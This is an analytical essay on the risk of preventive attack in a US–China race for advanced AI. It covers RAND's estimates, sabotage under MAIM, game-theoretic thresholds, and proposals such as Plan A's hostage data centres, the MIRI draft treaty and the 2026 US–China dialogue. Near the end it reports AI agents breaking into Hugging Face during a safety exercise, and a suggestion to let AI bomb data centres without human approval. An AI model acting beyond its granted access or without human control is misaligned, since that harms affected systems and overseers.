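### RAND's estimate

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined the political consequences of continued rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. After considering three scenarios, they rated the probability of war as low in absolute terms. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

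The study looks at four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The table applies them to AI.

| Variable | What would make an attack more likely | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Explosive growth and a lasting advantage for whoever is first | AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces |
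| How well an attack would work | The project depends on a few vital sites | Data centres are dispersed, hardened and duplicated |
| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can avoid a general war | The target can retaliate with nuclear weapons |
| Whether conflict looks inevitable | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | Leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

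Leaders' expectations about AGI seem to matter most. According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly, a government that is behind has time to catch up.

Even frightened leaders would need to hold several other beliefs before they attacked. In a passage that Clark quotes, the study describes leaders who think the shift will be irrevocable, that it will leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, that force can prevent it, and that they can avoid a general war. If each belief had a 50% chance of being present, to use a made-up number, and the four were independent, they would occur together only about 6% of the time. The chance would be higher than that because the beliefs are not independent.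 A government that is terrified of a rival's AI will probably find reasons to think an attack would work. Still, an attack is less likely if it requires all four beliefs than if it requires only one.

RAND disagrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors less than it seems to. RAND's low estimate is for the likelihood of war, while the deterrence regime they describe, MAIM, relies mainly on espionage and cyberattacks. One could consistently expect a good deal of sabotage and very little bombing, provided that the sabotage did not lead to bombing.

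### What leaders believe

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks MAIM into separate claims. The first is that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that, if China expects this, it will resort to sabotage to prevent it. Much of the public debate is about the second claim, but the first is just as uncertain.

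Rendall and colleagues doubt that many leaders hold such a view. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were racing to build it first. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. The American government has not behaved consistently either, repeatedly loosening its limits on advanced chip sales to China.

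An essay in AI Frontiers defends MAIM against critics who think states lack the foresight to act. It argues that intelligence agencies need little prompting to spy on a rival's AI projects, or cyber commands to prepare attacks on data centres, because such work is their job even when the stakes are low. Many American national security analysts already understand why superintelligence might matter, and the essay assumes that their Chinese counterparts do too.

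That is a good reason to expect espionage and contingency plans, but a weaker reason to expect attacks, which political leaders have to approve. In 1964 President Johnson decided against striking China's nuclear programme, although American officials had studied in some detail how to do it.

Leaders' views can also change fast. Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Rendall and his co-authors quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese officials have to decide how seriously to take it, even though it is not a policy. The AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 suggests that both now take the subject seriously, but holding talks does not mean that either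 would go to war over it.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who do not grasp how powerful AI may become will prepare badly for it, but convincing them could make them more willing to attack. He thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world.

Leaders could also be wrong about what AI can do. In an essay on AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to track an opponent's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence, because the opponent could use countermeasures. New ideas must also get through procurement and production before they change the balance of power. If he is right, an AI lead would not cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and the rival would have much less reason to strike.

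Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right that this difficulty is no reason to dismiss the risk. But a government would presumably want evidence before risking a war, and the difficulty makes it hard for a threatened state to say what would count as evidence.

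### Attacking a nuclear-armed rival

Most of the programmes that states have bombed belonged to countries without nuclear weapons, but the two leading AI powers both have them. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from training an AI model, which looks harmless from outside.

A simple calculation shows how much the decision to strike depends on what leaders expect. Suppose a government considers nuclear war and domination by its rival equally disastrous, and wants only to avoid both. Let r be the chance that the rival's AI would bring domination, w the chance that an attack would prevent it, and e the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war.

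- If the government waits, the chance of disaster is r.
- If it attacks, the chance of disaster is e + (1 − e) × r × (1 − w).
- It should therefore attack if e is below rw / (1 − r(1 − w)).

The table gives the highest risk of nuclear war at which attacking is still the better choice.

| Chance that the rival's AI brings domination | Attack has a 20% chance of preventing it | Attack has a 50% chance of preventing it |
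|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 80% | 44% | 67% |

A sceptical government would refuse to run almost any nuclear risk, while a convinced one would accept risks that look insane to everyone else. The figures make a strike look more attractive than it would be, because they ignore all the other harms of a war. If the government thinks nuclear war is twice as bad as domination, the 33% in the middle row falls to 14%.

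A strike succeeds only if it permanently prevents the rival from dominating the attacker. Delaying the rival by a few months is therefore enough only if a binding agreement takes effect, or the attacker gets its own advanced AI, before the rival recovers.

Governments have sometimes accepted risks of this size. Rendall and his co-authors point to the Cuban missile crisis and suggest that a state might again risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But the Soviet missiles were physical objects that could be photographed from the air, and everybody knew what they could do. Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over an air strike and ended the crisis with a bargain. The case is better evidence that a nuclear power would risk war over a rival's build-up than that it would attack first.

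Katzke and Futerman think a threatened state might hope to keep the war small by attacking only data centres and chip factories. Since neither side would want a nuclear war, the attacker could not be sure that the United States would retaliate with nuclear weapons, and might prefer the risk of nuclear retaliation to permanent insecurity. They add that a non-nuclear attack may be more likely because it seems less likely to provoke a nuclear response.

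Chinese nuclear thinking gives this argument some support. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", which relies on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. On that view, a smaller arsenal is enough if some of it would survive an attack. An American AI that could find China's missiles or shoot them all down would threaten that stability, but one that only made American companies richer would not. China may therefore care more about what the United States appears to be building its AI for than about how capable the AI is.

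Leaders might also act in a crisis on unfounded fears of a first strike. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so the two sides could easily disagree about who is ahead, and each might think it had a good chance of winning.

The danger may also be greater over Taiwan than at the data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and his co-authors think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Such a war might have several causes, with AI only making the final difference, so it would not much resemble the strike on a single programme that most of the models describe.

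### Whether sabotage would stay limited

Because a direct attack on a nuclear power is so dangerous, cyber sabotage is the most plausible form of preventive action, but it is also the hardest to use as a deterrent. If hackers secretly sabotage a training run, the builder may blame its own engineers and start again, having learned nothing about its rival's resolve. The attackers can demonstrate that resolve by making their role obvious, but this puts the builder under pressure to respond.

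Sabotage would also have to keep working. If each operation has a 70% chance of success and delays the builder by three months, the threatened state would need eight successes in a row to hold the builder back completely for two years. The chance of that is about 6%, and only 43% even if each operation has a 90% chance of success. The saboteur could try again after an early failure, but every discovered operation would help the builder improve its defences. The builder's AI might help too, so a state with a growing lead could become harder to sabotage.

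As its attempts to stop the rival fail, the threatened state must choose between accepting the rival's progress and escalating, as Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. Their steps are meant to give governments options short of war, but could also lead to war, since each failure leaves less time and makes the next, more violent step look more necessary.

In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. If they play only once, each does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead see what they call a trust dilemma, in which both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race and each will race only if it thinks the other will.

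An example with invented payoffs shows how changing one payoff can turn one of the two games into the other. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, and a side that holds back while the other sabotages it gets 0. If sabotaging a passive rival and pulling ahead is worth 4, both sides will sabotage and end up with 1. If the risk of losing control of the AI reduces that 4 to 2, each side would rather hold back, as long as it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

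Root similarly finds that conditions for cooperation can appear when the analysis includes the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A government that fears only its rival will tend to resort to sabotage, but it has something to gain from restraint if it also fears the technology.

Restraint also requires evidence that the other side is holding back. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about getting that evidence because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. Vaynman and Volpe identified these as the conditions under which inspections work best, but they expect AI in general to meet neither. Katzke and Futerman's view makes sense for a secret government project like the Manhattan Project. It fits present conditions less well, because private companies build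 the most advanced systems and sell access to them.

Both sides might also claim that the other started the conflict. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by three RAND researchers (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), assesses MAIM and its implications for policy. The essay in AI Frontiers that replies to it argues that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". A government that accepted this would see its own sabotage as self-defence. If that sabotage cut the power to a rival's data centre, the rival would probably see an unprovoked attack, and international law would mostly support that view, because building an AI system is not an armed attack.

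Secret operations carry another danger even when nobody escalates. Rendall and his co-authors point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. It would then overestimate its chances and refuse terms it ought to accept. The attacker could not easily correct the mistake, because revealing its access would let the other side cut it off.

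### Leader or follower?

In Burdette and Demelash's analysis, a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The threatened state is then the leader, because its advantage will shrink once the follower catches up. Most arguments about MAIM instead concern a follower attacking a leader that is about to finish developing AGI.

The attack condition gives some reasons why. Suppose a monopoly on AGI raises the leader's chance of winning a war from 50% to 90%, and the leader's chance returns to 50% if the follower catches up. The follower's chance falls from 50% to 10% if the leader gets AGI first. Each therefore faces a possible drop of 40 points. As in the earlier examples, δ is 0.9 and war costs each side 0.1 units unless the table gives other values, and each government decides only once. The table shows how sure a government would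 have to be that the drop was coming before an attack made sense.

| Position | Attack if the chance of the drop is above |
|---|---|
| Follower, before the rival has AGI | 67% |
| Follower that expects the leader to attack it anyway | 44% |
| Follower, with war costs of 0.2 each | Never |
| Leader with a monopoly | 56% |
| Leader whose AI halves its own losses from war | 42% |
| Leader, with war costs of 0.2 each | Never |

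The leader needs less certainty than the follower to strike over a potential loss of power of the same size, because it is more likely to win the war. It should also be more certain, because a leader with a monopoly on AGI has already seen what AGI can do and has to guess only whether the follower will catch up, while the follower has to guess whether AGI will transform the balance of power. If AGI is as powerful as its advocates expect, it may also reduce the leader's losses in a war.

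The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes an extreme case in which a country with AGI could put the equivalent of a nation of geniuses to work on weapons. That country might be able to defeat every other country at once, and might be tempted to launch a war of conquest before its rivals had AGI too.

Nuclear weapons restrain both sides in the table as long as they still work. If the follower's missiles would survive an attack, war would still be very damaging, and the leader should accept losing its monopoly. The leader's temptation to strike is dangerous mainly if AI can find or disable those missiles, which Fearon doubts. A leader also usually has more ways than a follower to protect its position without fighting, such as refusing to sell chips or using its lead to speed up research.

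Fear that the leader will attack gives the follower another reason to strike. A Chinese planner who read the RAND study might conclude that an American monopoly on AGI would lead to an attack on China's programme. In the table, that belief reduces the certainty the follower needs before striking from 67% to 44%. Burdette and Demelash may be right that the leader has the stronger incentive to strike once it has AGI, but the follower could anticipate this and strike first.

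## What could prevent a strike until an agreement binds?

A government that expects its rival to attack or dominate it has little reason to wait unless something changes before its strike deadline. A freeze would slow the rival's build-up, and audits would let the government see more of it. Other measures would limit what the rival could later do with its lead, or reduce what a state could gain by attacking.

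| Measure | What it changes | How soon it could work | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on large training runs | Speed of the build-up | Weeks, if both governments order it | Each side must believe the other's data centres are doing only permitted work |
| Chip declarations and audits | What the rival can see | Months for the largest sites, one to two years for full monitoring | Each side relies on its own auditors and equipment |
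| Data centres within the rival's reach | What the builder could later do | Years | Each side must trust the other not to destroy them without cause |
| Promises of restraint | What the builder could or would later do | Immediately for statements, years for technical limits | The threatened state must trust the builder's future leaders |
| An agreed right to strike violators | The gain from cheating | Once a treaty is in force | Each side must trust the other's judgement of the evidence |
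| Resilience | The gain from attacking | Months to years | Nobody |

The one to two years is an estimate from Plan A. The other dates are rough judgements.

### Counting the chips

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the project, gives the order of steps:

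1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so the governments can tell them to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check.
2. They locate the chips that already exist. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of them.
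3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing.

The project suggests that China might accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. A tie would also remove the power shift that might otherwise tempt China to strike. It is less clear why the United States would give up its lead, since the project assumes a far-sighted American government.

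Controlling new chips would quickly have a large effect. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, chips made after the deal would be three-quarters of the total within a year. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

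Even the missing 1.5% could matter eventually. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just under four years, 1.5% of a country's chips could train any model that all of its chips can train today. The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both estimates can be right, because matching today's models would not be decisive and Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress. But developers would have to publish their new algorithms, and people in a hidden programme could read them too.

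The larger problem is the wait for monitoring tools. If they take one to two years, a threatened state whose strike deadline is 18 months away might have to decide whether to strike before they work. Astral Codex Ten's summary describes no freeze for this period. The 2013 interim deal with Iran shows how useful a freeze can be, and the MIRI draft suggests what one might look like for AI. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would affect leading developers immediately. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At first, inspectors would stay with the chips.

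An AI freeze would be harder to verify than a reactor shutdown. Inspectors can see that chips are running, but they need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Until they can tell reliably, a freeze might have to stop some harmless work to satisfy a suspicious rival.

The United States could also pause alone, which would not require it to trust China. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They see this as a weakness, because such a short pause would barely delay superintelligence. But it might help prevent a strike, since China would have less to fear if it expected to catch up. The United States would then have to worry about being overtaken.

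### Data centres as hostages

Plan A would hold back software while letting the supply of chips grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

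According to Forethought, the project's answer is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, a scheme that puts each country's data centres where the other can destroy them. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival government. If either country broke the agreement, the other would cut off the messages and bomb the sites.

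The scheme works only if the rival detects a violation almost immediately and is willing and able to destroy the data centres before the cheat can copy its models elsewhere. Even a few days' delay could be too long, because the intelligence explosion might be over by then. Forethought worries most about whether the rival would be willing. Fear of retaliation helps nuclear deterrence by discouraging the first attack, but here it would discourage the rival from punishing the cheat, which could destroy the rival's data centres in return.

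China would have a particular reason to hesitate. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have slightly less than twice China's compute in 2040. Each country would also store reserve chips where its rival could not reach them, and the American reserve would be ten times the size of China's. If China enforced the agreement and the United States retaliated, China would end up much further behind.

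Judging by the same figures, exposed sites could invite an early attack. An American government that wanted its old lead back could bomb the Chinese data centres in Canada, lose its own in Mongolia, and end up ten times ahead. The attack would also wreck much of America's own economy. That is a strong deterrent, but China would have to rely on every future American president seeing it that way.

An unreliable threat of destruction might still be enough to prevent cheating. In the earlier variation on Gan's example, where punishment left a cheat with nothing, a 22% chance of punishment was enough. If detection, destruction and willingness each have a 60% chance, the chance of all three is about 22%. In that example, a successful breakout was worth 3.2, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. If stored-up compute raised the value of a breakout to 5, punishment would need a 50% chance,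 or nearly 80% for each of the three.

Forethought would rather ban new chips and chip factories at first and let software improve slowly. Governments could add hardware later if this went well, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. A ban would also stop the growth in compute that makes a pause harder to maintain in Gan's model. Forethought accepts that relying on software may produce AI whose reasoning people cannot read, and that software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. The AI Futures Project does not insist on its own version, and told one critic that Plan S, a much longer halt, might be even better.

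Neither country could move most of its data centres abroad within a year or two. Hostage sites might therefore help to sustain an agreement in the 2030s, but they would come too late for a government whose deadline for striking falls before then.

### Promises from a state that will be stronger

The builder could instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear from its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They see two main obstacles.

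The shift in power can itself weaken a penalty for breaking a promise. The penalty works only if it exceeds what the builder would gain by breaking the promise, and that gain comes later, when the builder is much stronger. Suppose the United States deposits assets worth 5% of its economy with a third country and would lose them if it broke its word. If AI then makes the American economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth only 0.5% of it. Damage to its reputation might also matter less to a country that no longer needed allies or trading partners.

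The other obstacle is that intentions change. A president may make a sincere promise that the next one doesn't keep, and even a leader who stays in office may become more aggressive once domination looks possible. No government has ever held that much power, so rivals would have no precedent for how one would use it.

Simply spending money to show good faith doesn't help. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a peaceful builder and 50 to an aggressive one, which expects to dominate everyone later. The peaceful builder would spend up to 20 to prove its intentions, but the aggressive one would spend the same. Patell and Guest therefore prefer costs that the builder pays only if it breaks its promise.

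One version would put American chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States launched a preventive strike. This resembles Plan A's hostage sites, but the United States could start alone and with fewer chips. The United States might later try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack both the host and the target of its strike at the same time.

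The strongest promises would remove the option of attacking. Developers could build AI that refuses to help threaten other countries, or weapons that fire only in response to aggression. But nobody knows how to make AI refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no second, secret system, and that its AI would not help build a less restrained successor. Even ordinary scientific research might lead to new weapons. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips able to enforce limits on AI could take several years to develop.

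Changes to American law could come sooner. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could close the exceptions that let presidents delay telling it about covert operations. The wording would matter, since a 2014 bill might not have covered a fast attack by autonomous weapons. It defined a significant armed conflict as one lasting more than a week and involving members of the armed forces. That bill and two later attempts at reform failed. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for secret AI weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons are coming.

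But partial reassurance can be enough to prevent a strike. In the earlier example of talks that end too late, the threatened state would wait if it saw at least a 39% chance of an agreement that preserved the balance of power. The same calculation applies to a promise of restraint. The table shows how likely the promise must be to hold for the threatened state to wait, depending on how sure that state is that AI will bring the full power shift.

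| Chance that AI brings the full shift | Builder leaves the threatened state the savings from peace | Builder takes those savings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 89% |
| 80% | 24% | 86% |
| 60% | No promise needed | 81% |

The middle column supports Patell and Guest's view that restraint is much easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure what AI will do. The last column is less encouraging, because a promise not to destroy the threatened state may not be enough to keep it from attacking if it expects to do badly in every later negotiation.

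### A treaty that permits strikes

Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against any state or organisation that is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the party must first try measures such as sanctions. An attacker must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 by killing its leader would probably break the rule against taking territory or overthrowing a government.

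Scher and colleagues argue that states would take such action anyway if they understood the danger, so it is better to write down when it is acceptable. This argument has some merit, because under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction each state decides for itself which projects threaten it. Under a treaty with a fixed training limit, a builder at least knows what to avoid.

But the clause that makes the threat believable, a promise by the parties not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, also makes attacking easier. If the parties keep that promise, an attacker suffers less harm, and that harm is the factor that matters most in the attack condition. If nobody believes the promise, the clause adds little to the threats that states can already make.

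Article XII could mostly deter violations or mostly license attacks, depending on how well the monitoring works. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, good detection would make strikes unnecessary, while poor detection would lead to some strikes against states that were keeping the rules. The draft requires only "credible evidence", which the attacking state judges itself, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards.

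The draft gives the accused state a chance to clear itself. The state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours if they are called in. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could presumably block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other with an unresolved suspicion and a treaty that permits it to act. It would be safer to bring Article XII into force only after inspectors had been working for some time. The existing plan is already to start with transparency measures and add the stricter rules in stages.

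Article XII also covers states that never sign the treaty. Applied to them, it is closer to a licence, because they have promised nothing and would have no seat on the Council. The draft relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, but most international lawyers do not think that right covers threats that are not imminent.

### Making an attack less useful

RAND's proposal needs no agreement. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is for the country to be able to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They draw on changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

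Resilience can prevent a strike without guaranteeing that the programme would survive one. With the earlier numbers for Debs and Monteiro's game, an attack is not worthwhile if its chance of stopping the programme is below about 56%. If the threatened state expects AI to leave it with no chance of winning a war, the threshold falls to 32%. Resilience is therefore less effective against a rival that has more to fear from the build-up.

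The second part of the strategy reduces the defender's own motive to strike. If the United States expects to withstand whatever weapons China develops with AI, it has less reason to attack Chinese data centres. China could take the same approach.

However, resilience takes time to build, and a rival may see that its chance to attack is running out. It may also find a well-protected American programme more threatening, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. The strategy also conflicts with Plan A, which relies on keeping data centres exposed. A country that had spent billions protecting its data centres might be unwilling to move them within range of its rival, and a programme spread across many sites would be harder to audit.

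### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US–China dialogue announced in September 2026 is far more modest than any of these treaty proposals. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to their statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that term for AI in general, while China calls it an AI dialogue.

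According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Shared testing methods could eventually help governments agree on what counts as a dangerous model, which any limit on capabilities would require.

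The incident channel could prevent a different kind of conflict, one that starts when a government mistakes an AI accident for an attack. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If runaway American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for sabotage and respond in kind. A quick warning would help if China believed it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who points out that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. The channel would do little about a deliberate build-up that both sides can already see.

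Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency gave a vaguer version, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control". If the two countries followed Bessent's version, they would have to reject a suggestion by Forethought for making the threat behind hostage data centres more believable, which was to let AI systems bomb a cheat's data centres without waiting for human approval.

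None of these commitments limits training, counts chips or lets inspectors into a data centre, so none brings a binding agreement much closer. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thinks September's results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow at present. China is behind but still believes it can catch up, which makes it less willing to accept limits but also gives it a reason not to attack.

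American policy may be weakening that belief. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The restrictions may slow China's build-up, but they don't slow the American one or assure China about how the United States would use its lead.

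The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office, and work on Plan A's monitoring tools would take one or both of those years if it began now.
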